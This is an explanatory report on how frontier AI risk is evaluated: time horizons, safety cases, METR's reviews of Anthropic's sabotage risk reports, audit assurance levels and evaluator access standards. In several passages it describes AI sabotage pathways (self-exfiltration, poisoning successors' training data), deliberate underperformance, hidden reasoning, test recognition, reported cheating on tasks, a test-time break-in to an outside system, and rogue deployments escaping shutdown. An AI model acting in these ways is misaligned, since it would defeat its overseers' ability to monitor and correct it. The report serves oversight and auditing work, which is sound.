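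Equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A company that expects a fixed number of doublings before a model reaches its threshold could misjudge how much warning it has.

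Evaluators need both a tailored test and a fixed one. They should use the tailored test to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the threshold represents real danger. The fixed test continues the record of results over time and lets outsiders compare them. A growing gap between the two tests' results would suggest that the fixed test is out of date.

### Changing a test without losing the record

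When a fixed test goes out of date, evaluators can replace it and run older models on the new version. In its January 2026 revision, METR added 73 tasks to those it had kept, which brought the total to 228 and roughly doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours. It also moved to new testing software, then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before and published the old and new figures together.

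| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Without the second column, anyone comparing a new model with GPT-5's published score would have mistaken part of the change in the test for progress in AI. The revision also affected the trend. Since 2023 the horizon had doubled every 165 days on the old suite, but every 131 days on the new one. If a framework had set a threshold at three hours, the revision would have moved GPT-5 from below it to above it without any change to the model.

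METR also checked how much of the shift came from the software by running five models on the original tasks with both the old and the new program. The horizons did not move in a consistent direction across the five models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. On the new tasks, the two programs gave very similar results for the three models METR tried. METR concluded that the new tasks and chance explained most of the change. A company that revises its own tests could also change one thing at a time and publish the comparison.

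METR acknowledged that it had no strict rule for choosing the new tasks and that their difficulty was probably slightly different, so it was now measuring a slightly different quantity. This matters little for a research group with no model to sell, but a developer could use the same freedom to move its threshold. Writing down the selection rule beforehand, as AISI does with its methods, would remove most of that freedom.

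METR left out some of the other 19 models because they were too far behind the best of their time to affect the trend. Others were no longer publicly available. For the oldest models, it kept the old estimates and joined the two series. Developers retire models every few months, so evaluators will keep losing access to old ones unless developers agree to keep a few available to them.

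## From test scores to reviewed arguments, October 2025 to late 2026

By 2025, test scores alone could no longer rule out a danger, but evaluators such as METR still thought the best models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. To defend that view, a company had to combine test scores with other evidence, such as how it had trained the model and who had checked its work, and explain why the evidence as a whole was convincing. Engineers call a document that makes this kind of argument a safety case.

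### Claim, argument, evidence and assumptions

British regulators have required safety cases from operators of offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to show that its platform is safe, whatever the design.

Suppose an AI company wants its staff to use a new model for programming. It claims that the model will not sabotage the company's safety research. It argues that effective sabotage takes many steps, that the model cannot complete that many without making mistakes, and that colleagues would notice the mistakes. As evidence, it has the model's results on long tasks and an experiment in which staff planted flaws in code and counted how many the reviewers found. It assumes that its testers got the model to perform as well as it can, that the model did not underperform on purpose, and that colleagues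 actually read the code.

If the next model can complete long tasks without mistakes, the company can keep its claim but needs a new argument for it, perhaps one based on automatic monitoring of everything the model writes. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments by type. A company can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. They expected companies to rely on inability first and to need the other arguments as models improved.

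A company has to amend a capability threshold if it turns out to be set at the wrong level, but it can keep "the risk is low enough" as its criterion indefinitely. Somebody still has to decide how low is low enough. Otherwise, the company can accept more risk as the model becomes more capable, without changing the criterion's wording.

### Indicators that an assumption has failed

In most industries, engineers write a safety case before a product enters service and seldom revise it. Carmen Cârlan and colleagues thought AI changed too fast for this. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), they proposed a system based on methods for self-driving cars. The company links important claims in its safety case to measurable indicators, each with a limit. When an indicator passes its limit, software flags the claim that depends on it and any larger claim that depends on that one. Staff then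 have to repair the argument or withdraw the conclusion. The paper demonstrates the system on an argument about a model's hacking ability.

In the programming example, one indicator could be the share of the model's code that a colleague reads before the company uses it. If the argument requires 95% and the share falls to 80%, the argument no longer supports the claim, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. In audit terms, the indicator shows when a validity condition has failed.

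This works only for assumptions that somebody wrote down and can measure. A company can count unread code, but it cannot reliably measure whether a model is underperforming on purpose. Cârlan and colleagues also stress that the original argument has to be right, especially where the possible harm is severe.

### The pilot of October 2025

Anthropic's policy at the time required a written case about misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend) once a model passed a certain threshold. No model had reached it, but the company wrote a case early as practice. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a forum post, called it the first thing like a safety case that any developer had produced for a model. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that they avoided the term "safety case" because they were not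 arguing that the risk had reached a level set in advance. They described the existing risk and called it "very low, but not completely negligible".

The report covered nine pathways by which Claude Opus 4 might commit sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of its successors, copying itself out of the company, or skewing decisions in a government that used it. The chance that at least one pathway leads to catastrophe is no greater than the sum of the nine separate chances. If each were a hypothetical 1 in 10,000, the combined chance would be at most 9 in 10,000. METR accepted this step, so the dispute was about the separate pathways and three claims that applied to all of them. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks longer than tens of minutes, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

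For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluators read the unredacted text, a critical review by an internal Anthropic team, samples of test data, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out that the model had reached the company's next autonomy threshold. They also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including whether it had trained the model to hide an ability, whether the model had ever underperformed deliberately, and whether METR had seen the model's reasoning in its original form. METR then asked to interview employees who had not read the company's answers. It completed only one interview before publication, and that employee's account was broadly consistent with those answers.

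One question on the list was whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Developers look for bad intentions in that reasoning, but a model penalized in training for what it writes there may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report. Bowman and colleagues add that the exercise led Anthropic to change how it trained models so that their reasoning would be easier to monitor.

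METR agreed, with reservations, that the risk was very low. It thought Opus 4 might pursue a bad aim or recognise a test by something like instinct, without reasoning about it in writing. Anthropic's tests of good behaviour would then be weaker evidence than the company supposed. METR also found that Anthropic had not explained how complex sabotage would have to be in two of the pathways. An early draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had dealt with the others.

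### Claude Opus 4.6 and the two versions

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a second report, for Claude Opus 4.6. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Drops Claude Risk Report Days After Its AI Safety Chief Resigns* explains that the model was approaching Anthropic's next safety level, and that the company chose to apply the stricter scrutiny instead of arguing about whether the model had reached that level.

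The conclusion was again "very low but not negligible", though the reasons for it had changed. Anthropic no longer claimed that its model became unreliable after tens of minutes. It argued that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that its tests had found none, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. It also argued that the model's limited ability to reason out of sight and carry out long plans, together with security and monitoring, would make ambitious harm very difficult.

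METR received the five passages that Anthropic had redacted, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the report's conclusion but made two major objections. The first was that Anthropic's behavioural tests relied on artificial scenarios, which the model could probably recognise, and had missed some real misbehaviour. While measuring time horizons, METR had counted 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against 5 for its predecessor, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR was therefore uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide dangerous goals.

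The second objection was that Anthropic offered little evidence of what the model could not do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR wanted predictions that could turn out wrong, such as a list of long tasks the model would fail.

METR also found that Anthropic's list of conditions under which its conclusion would carry over to later models omitted the condition that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale. A rival with weaker safeguards could give the model better opportunities for sabotage than it would have at Anthropic.

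After Anthropic revised its report, METR withdrew 2 significant and 6 minor issues. One of the significant issues was that dangerous goals could also arise in stages of training that Anthropic had not discussed. METR published a review of each version, and METR (2026) recommends the first, which covers the original report. The first review shows outsiders which weaknesses Anthropic had overlooked until someone pointed them out, and the second takes account of the passages Anthropic replaced. METR also marked the issues it withdrew because of private information from Anthropic, so readers know which answers they have to take on trust.

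Those private answers did not always favour the company. In one experiment, the model had seemed good at doing a suspicious task unnoticed, but Anthropic disclosed that flaws in the experiment had probably exaggerated this skill. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected flaws.

METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. At the time, nobody knew that an early version of the model had broken into a real outside system in January, during a hacking test that was supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search missed the case and that staff found it in August while gathering records to share with METR. Anthropic then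 searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The January case happened during a test, not in public use, so it does not contradict METR's statement. But a lack of known incidents is weaker evidence of safety when the search for them is too narrow, as Anthropic's first search was.

### Sixteen employees and one missing answer

METR's next review covered a different danger, that models could take over research and speed it up beyond anyone's control. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the chance of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low, because the model could not replace even the company's entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy, so its main evidence was the same survey of 16 employees.

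METR obtained the survey questions, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects above all to the range of answers. Employees had to judge whether the model could, with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. Sixteen employees who each thought the chance was 30% would all have chosen it, and the company could have reported a unanimous no. Staff could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use the results to decide whether the model needed the next level of safeguards, which could have encouraged them to understate its abilities.

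Five of the 16 employees had at first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that, in the end, none believed the model met the threshold. METR had accepted this account in its March review, while noting that the follow-up might have put pressure on people. In the new round of questions, Anthropic revealed that one of the five had never directly answered, so the accurate result was 15 employees below 50% and one missing answer. The change to the count was small, but METR could not have discovered it from the company's summary.

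METR also disputed the argument itself, because a model that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could speed research up enormously without fully automating it. METR (2026) wrote in a summary that the conclusion was right but the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish it. METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

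This review also came in two versions. METR wrote the second expecting Anthropic to correct the survey result, so that version left out the survey issue and a minor one. By the time METR finished both versions in late April, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the reviews covered.

### August 2026: from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report covered models up to 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but thought the evidence might still support the old rating.

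Neither word has a number attached, so an outsider cannot tell whether the estimate doubled or grew a hundredfold. Since Anthropic has not said which rating would be too high, nobody can say how much closer the company is to having to stop. A company that would change its rating before it had to is still more believable than one whose rating never changes.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post with the same name as the document it discusses, notes that Anthropic kept its rating for the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence because its best tests had become too easy. Anthropic raised its risk rating for known biological and chemical weapons after finding that some filters had been off for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats the filter lapse as the most serious disclosure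 in the risk report.

Cârlan and colleagues wanted to catch this kind of failure. The company's argument about biological weapons depended on its filters being on, but they were off for part of its traffic. A simple indicator, such as the percentage of conversations passing through the filters, would have revealed the gap on the first day.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, has also piloted a review of an Anthropic risk report. METR lacks this expertise and had left the biology and chemistry chapters out of its May review. According to *Review of the CB risk determination*, a forum post about the later Mythos 5.1, SecureBio said that to reach a public conclusion, a reviewer needs all the non-public data behind the company's decision and answers to follow-up questions. The post criticizes Anthropic for disclosing no such outside assessment for Mythos 5.1, although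 the company's decision relied largely on subjective evidence.

### The October review and its expiry date

Anthropic divided its August argument about misalignment into eight claims. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), another forum post, describes this part of the document as more formal than the rest. Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to be very good at doing harm unnoticed, that its tests were very unlikely to have missed widespread, severe misalignment, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from lesser kinds. It considered its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had dangerous goals in all circumstances.

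It also listed ways it might be wrong. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, 2026) highlights the possibility that models are better at recognising tests, and at understanding how the company watches them, than its researchers believe.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call the review relatively lightweight because they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or training in good behaviour. They judged the report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples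 that the company had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing from the company but kept its conclusions. The report had been public for two months by then. The clearest change that followed was that Anthropic announced broader access terms for outside evaluators, which METR expected to apply to its later work.

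METR and Anthropic both said "low", but they would disagree sharply about a more capable model. Catastrophe of this kind requires that the model has a dangerous aim (with probability *a*), that it is able to carry the aim out (*b*), and that the safeguards fail to stop it (*s*). The risk is then

*R* = *a* × *b* × *s*

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. All the numbers below are invented, since neither organisation published such estimates. The company puts *a* at 1% and *s* at 10%. A more sceptical reviewer puts them at 20% and 50%.

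| Chance that the model is able to do it (*b*) | Risk by the company's figures | Risk by the reviewer's figures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20 |

While the model is weak, the company and the reviewer might both call the risk low. Once a model is able to do the damage, the company might still estimate a low risk, while the reviewer's estimate would be alarming, even though both have changed their minds only about the model's ability. An agreement that depends on *b* being small therefore ends with the first model for which it isn't. Evidence about safeguards could partly carry over to that model, but evidence that earlier models lacked the ability cannot.

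One can roughly estimate how soon that might be. If dangerous sabotage requires a time horizon four times that of the July models (another invented figure), the time horizon would have to double twice. At the rate METR measured after its January revision, one doubling every 131 days, the conclusion would last 262 days from 15 July, until early April 2027. If progress were 1.9 times as fast, as METR later estimated for Anthropic's models, it would last 138 days, until 30 November 2026. METR published its review on 20 October, when 97 of those days had passed.

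The real date could be earlier or later, because a time horizon on software tasks is a poor measure of skill at covert sabotage. The conclusion could also stop holding without a stronger model, if the same model got better tools or if Anthropic let it work unsupervised for longer or gave it access to more sensitive systems. Each of these changes would be a sensible indicator for a dynamic safety case. But the most important indicator is what the models can do, and Kinniment and colleagues found in November that the relevant abilities were getting harder to measure, so reviewers might not see the date approaching.

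Anthropic has released new models since July. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively accepted the company's November judgement that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 was still low. That judgement may well be correct, but METR's October review is not evidence for it.

In November METR also reviewed the August report's section on automated research, with much more access to non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR now had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on the redacted material.

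### Four companies in one month

In all these reviews, Anthropic wrote the argument and METR responded. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR chose the question itself and put it to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether AI agents that the companies used internally could start a rogue deployment, in which agents keep running outside their developer's control.

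METR decided in advance that its assessment would cover 16 February to 16 March 2026, and it published the report on 19 May, two months after that window closed. At the start of the report, METR states that nothing the four companies redacted was important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

METR organised the evidence by what an agent would need to act, including the ability, the inclination and the opportunity. To test ability, it set eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to imitate sunlight. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that agents could rebuild complex programs without seeing the original code, a task that would take people weeks. To assess inclination, METR charted real incidents by how far the agent had knowingly overstepped its instructions and how deceptive it had been. URIBurner's *AI Safety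 Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a summary of the report, counts 44 incidents. It says METR's main finding was that the agents of early 2026 could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but not one robust enough to survive a serious effort to shut it down.

Studying several companies together meant that METR could find problems common across the industry and that no single company decided which argument to present. However, METR depended on all four companies to take part, and choosing the question in advance left some subjects out. According to URIBurner, METR left out agents undermining human control by indirect means, for which Anthropic's sabotage reports included several pathways.

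### When is an argument good enough?

A reviewed argument has no pass mark, and even where a company's policy contains a standard, the company may have to interpret it first. When Anthropic argued in 2025 that its new safeguards met its own policy, it first conceded that the requirement had several reasonable readings, then stated which one it would use. Mowshowitz criticizes the threshold for novel biological weapons in the Mythos 5.2 assessment on similar grounds. Expert graders had rated no team's plan above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mowshowitz asked which score would have crossed the threshold.

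METR's closest thing to a fail mark is a "critical" issue, meaning one serious enough to make METR reject the company's conclusion. It found none in its first three reviews, though in May it wrote that it would probably have called some issues critical without evidence from outside the report. So a company can submit an inadequate argument and still have METR uphold its conclusion. This is reasonable, since a bad argument does not make a model dangerous, but it gives the company less reason to write a better one.

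One reply to the lack of a pass mark is that it would have gone out of date, as the thresholds did, whereas people can revise a reviewed argument without changing a threshold. METR probably gave a better answer in March, when it asked for predictions that could fail. If a company states before training its next model which results would make it withdraw its conclusion, outsiders can hold it to that statement, and the company can still openly change its reasons when it learns more.

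The approach also relies on the reviewer's judgement. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that anyone could easily check. Better evidence will have to come from open scientific argument, which researchers elsewhere cannot join if the data stays private. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics also doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it depends on the company's cooperation.

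METR partly addresses this by publishing its reasons. Its first three reviews list each issue and its severity, so a reader who thinks METR was too lenient about the staff survey can reject that step and keep the rest. More reviewers would also help. Anthropic's internal team reviewed the pilot, and in August the company included a review by Claude of the company's misalignment assessment. But neither employees nor the model under assessment can replace a second outside reviewer, and METR has been the only outside reviewer of most of these arguments.

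Finally, the company chooses what to argue. It can emphasise its best evidence and leave out an awkward pathway, and a reviewer who answers point by point may never notice the gap. METR knew the subject well enough to find some gaps, including the missing condition about rival developers and the possibility of fast research without full automation. Facts inside the company are harder for outsiders to notice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several that Anthropic itself disclosed in August, including that unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources and that training had again put pressure on models' written reasoning. METR had caught the first case of such pressure in 2025 because its list of assumptions led Anthropic to go back and check.

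## Rules for the evaluators themselves, 2025 and 2026

METR's list of assumptions would have been just as useful if Anthropic's thresholds had been higher or lower. Rules about how evaluators work can also outlast the criteria evaluators apply, because a company can revise a threshold without changing an evaluator's access, time, pay or right to publish. In early 2025 evaluators had few such rules, and most worked under confidential contracts that they negotiated individually.

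### Checking a company against its own framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outsider could check whether a company follows its own safety framework. It does not address whether the framework is any good. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had already promised to commission such reviews.

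The paper compares six kinds of reviewer, including law firms and management consultants. The four largest accounting firms do well on almost everything, since they review compliance for a living and handle secrets for banks and defence companies, but they know little about advanced AI. METR and Apollo Research know the models but had never done a compliance review. An accounting firm could therefore lead the work and hire an evaluator for the technical parts, although staff may then be unsure who is responsible for what.

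Reviewers' findings depend on the evidence they can see. If a company's framework says that a safety team will test every model before release, an organisation chart shows that the team exists, and a written procedure shows that the company planned the tests. Interviews may reveal that staff skip the tests when a launch is late, though employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation or stand to gain financially from a release. System logs show whether the tests ran, on which model and on what date. Each kind of evidence is better than the last, but it also exposes more secrets and takes more staff time.

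Reviewers then have to grade what they found. Grading each promise as the company wrote it takes the least work. Reviewers can also break a promise into yes-or-no checks. Homewood and colleagues illustrate this with a promise that a safety case will stay accurate after release, which they divide into five checks, such as whether two employees are assigned to monitor it and whether staff review the threats every quarter. As a third option, reviewers can grade how mature each process is, on a scale from improvised to best in class, and they usually ask for the middle level. This encourages a company to keep improving but takes a lot of work to set up.

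Vague promises weaken all of these methods. In its first framework, OpenAI described its risk thresholds as "speculative", and a reviewer cannot easily tell whether a model passed a threshold that the company was still working out. Homewood and colleagues want companies to replace phrases such as "may also solicit external expert input" with a statement of when they will seek that input.

The paper doesn't estimate what a review would cost. Fees rise with the hours a reviewer works, and managers, lawyers and interviewed staff also lose time. Some of these costs are as high for a small company as for a large one. In the cheapest version, an accounting firm reads only high-level documents, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't delay any releases, whatever the result, so outsiders would learn very little. In the most thorough version, reviewers see everything, including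 the logs, and the company publishes a summary and holds back certain releases until it complies in key areas. Even then, the company could decide which findings to accept, so an unwelcome finding might not delay a release.

### Which version of the framework applies

Homewood and colleagues recommend a review every 12 months for companies that want to do more than the minimum. But a framework can change several times in a year, as Anthropic's did in 2026, and a reviewer who applies only the latest version may excuse a breach of an earlier one.

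For example, suppose a framework requires a company to test its best model every three months. The company tests on 15 January and misses the next date, 15 April. On 1 July it changes the interval to six months, and on 10 July it tests again. An evaluator who used only the July version would find that the company complied all year, even though it had been in breach of the earlier version for eleven weeks.

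The fairest rule is to judge each action by the version of the standard in force at the time. Accountants do much the same when a new auditing standard applies only to periods after a stated date. But this rule lets a company avoid breaking a requirement by weakening it shortly beforehand. Anthropic narrowed its security requirement eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, so a reviewer following this rule would have checked the release against the narrower version.

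For any requirement that changed during the period, the reviewer should also say whether the company would have met the old one. Failing the old requirement would not count as a breach, but readers would know that the revision had changed the result. If the framework changes while a review is under way, the reviewer should finish with the version it began with and note what the new one would change. Otherwise a company could escape an awkward review by publishing a new framework.

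### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who spent three weeks with a model and one who spent a year inside the company can both report that they found no serious problem. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such findings. They are especially concerned about what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part of a company, such as a single model, and draws a conclusion about the whole.

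| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor has to assume | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | Remote use of several model versions, the model's written reasoning, the ability to switch filters off, a few internal documents | The company's statements are true | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack |
| AAL-2 | Months | Partial access to the model's internal data, samples of logs, safety cases, records of decisions, staff interviews | The samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure |
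| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to models, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspection of hardware, unannounced visits | The hardware supply and the cryptography are sound | The company kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even if it tried to cheat |

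An auditor at AAL-1 can notice that a model writes working attack code or that a written policy plainly contradicts the company's other documents, but would miss a model or training run that the company had not mentioned. An auditor at AAL-2 can catch carelessness and selective reporting of the best results, but could still miss determined fraud. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 might one day be needed to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

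The assumption at AAL-2 that samples are typical is important. Suppose staff skipped a required safety step in 5% of a company's decisions. An auditor who checks 20 decisions at random has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing no violation. Checking 60 cuts that chance to about 5%. These probabilities don't apply if the company chooses the sample.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising their methods. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment soon. By December 2026, METR had conducted an eleven-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study was as long as an AAL-2 audit and had some of the same access, but it covered only that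 question, not the company's practices as a whole. AAL-1 is therefore in use and AAL-2 is within reach, but nobody has shown that AAL-3 or AAL-4 can work.

The cost estimates are very uncertain. An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. Auditing all twelve companies with frameworks on METR's list at AAL-2 every year would cost $12 million a year at $1 million each. Large AI companies can afford that, so a shortage of qualified auditors is probably the bigger obstacle.

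Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and say the leading companies should reach AAL-2 soon. Even the highest level doesn't show whether the criterion behind a conclusion was sensible.

### A finding from issue to expiry

Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them fail. They propose checking each part of a company about as often as it changes. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release, once or twice a year. A new model, a large training run or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would monitor things that can change within hours, such as filter settings, and alert the auditor when they moved outside agreed limits.

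In a hypothetical example, an auditor concludes on 2 March, at AAL-2, that a model with its filters on gives novices no substantial help in making biological weapons. The auditor attaches four validity conditions: the filters cover at least 99.9% of conversations; the model and its tools stay the same; the model without filters scores no more than 40% on the auditor's private test, using the best known methods; and the finding expires on 1 September regardless. In March the unfiltered model scores 31% on that test.

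| Date | Event | How the auditor learns of it | Status of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The auditor issues the finding | | Valid |
| 20 March | A new product sends 3% of conversations around the filters | Continuous monitoring | Suspended |
| 24 March | The company fixes this, and the auditor confirms it from the logs | Continuous monitoring | Valid again from this date |
| 11 May | The company gives the model a tool for planning laboratory work | The company reports the change, which triggers a review | Suspended |
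| 25 May | The model scores 36% with the tool | Retest | Reissued, with the tool included |
| 6 July | Researchers elsewhere publish a better way to prompt models, and this one scores 44% with it | The publication triggers a retest | Lapsed |

By 6 July nothing at the company had changed since the retest, but people had learned how to get more out of the model. Under a system like FIPS 140, where a certificate covers one exact version of a product until a fixed date, the finding would have remained valid until September. The filters may still stop anyone who tries the new method, so the higher score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. But the auditor no longer has grounds for the March conclusion, and the company should stop quoting it. The repair on 24 March also shouldn't make the finding valid for the four days before it, when some users could reach the model without filters.

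Too many conditions would make findings almost useless. If a finding has eight independent conditions, each with a 5% chance of failing in any month, the chance that all hold for six months is 0.95⁴⁸, or about 9%. Half of such findings would lapse within two months, many because of trivial changes. Auditors therefore need to decide beforehand which changes are large enough to matter. Accountants have long made this decision about errors in company accounts. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditors have not yet agreed how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new review.

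Some of these alerts also depend on the company's cooperation. In the example, the auditor learned about the laboratory tool because the company reported it. A company that wants to keep a favourable finding has a reason to describe a change as minor, so the contract should specify which changes the company must report and what happens if it doesn't.

### AEF-1 and four days with Astra

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, wrote AEF-1, a standard for the conditions under which evaluators should work. Brundage and colleagues describe it as the first set of standards for evaluating the most advanced AI. SecureBio, the biology evaluator, helped write AEF-1 and explains under five headings how it applies the standard.

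Evaluators first need enough access to the model. SecureBio tests a version as close as possible to the one the public will get, and also asks for one without filters or refusal training to see what the model could do if its safeguards failed. It avoids conflicts of interest by never accepting money that depends on its results, and it discloses all funding. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. It reports which tests it ran, which versions it had, and how long it had them. Developers may ask it to remove trade secrets from a report but cannot remove a poor result, and SecureBio tells readers whether anything it left out affects its conclusions.

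None of these rules specifies a dangerous score, so AEF-1 does not need rewriting when a company revises a threshold. Evaluators can apply it to both a 2024 hacking test and its replacement.

The standard had little force in the evaluation of OpenAI's Astra. AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. According to NPR, SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to five and that SecureBio had reduced the scope of its assessment. It then received only four. Even an AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks.

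SecureBio had little more time with an earlier model, GPT-5.5, which it could use for six weekdays, from 2 to 9 April 2026. It ran its question-and-answer tests and several longer tasks, and three of its scientists spent a total of about 22 hours in conversation with the model. SecureBio did not systematically try to break the safeguards, and reported that it was uncertain whether they would withstand a highly motivated user. OpenAI had turned off its separate biology filter, but the model still refused most of one set of protein-design tasks, which left little to analyse.

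For its next model, OpenAI also supplied a version without trained refusals, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. This version got the highest score SecureBio had recorded on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, though its method would be inconvenient in practice. The normal version refused the task outright, so testing it alone would have shown that the safeguards held in this test, but not how capable the model was at the task.

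AEF-1 relies on disclosure, so an evaluator that gets four days can still publish if it tells readers how long it had. Disclosure is much better than silence, but a company that gives an evaluator too little time loses little if the evaluator goes ahead anyway. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the companies have "all the bargaining power" and that only a legal requirement would change this.

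Evaluators could do more without waiting for a law. They could agree that if they have less than some minimum time to test a model, perhaps ten business days, they will publish their results only as preliminary observations, without a judgement on the risk. A company that wants to cite an independent assessment would then have a reason to give them enough time. The agreement would fail if one evaluator ignored it to win work, which is a good argument for adopting it through the Forum.

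### How much access is appropriate

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it precisely. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that under the code, developers of models that could pose systemic risks should provide this access for free. In January 2026, researchers proposed three access levels that they thought matched the code's different requirements.

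Black-box access, the lowest level, lets evaluators send the model questions and read its answers, and gives them minimal information about it. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and includes substantial documentation. White-box access lets evaluators study the weights and gives them comprehensive information. The researchers treat the time available separately. SecureBio's experience supports this, since it had a great deal of access to GPT-5.5 but only for a week.

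Access levels describe what the evaluator can see, while assurance levels describe how far readers can rely on the conclusion. An evaluator with full access to the weights but only four days to study them may produce a weaker finding than one with black-box access and two months. Anthropic has since set out three access tiers of its own.

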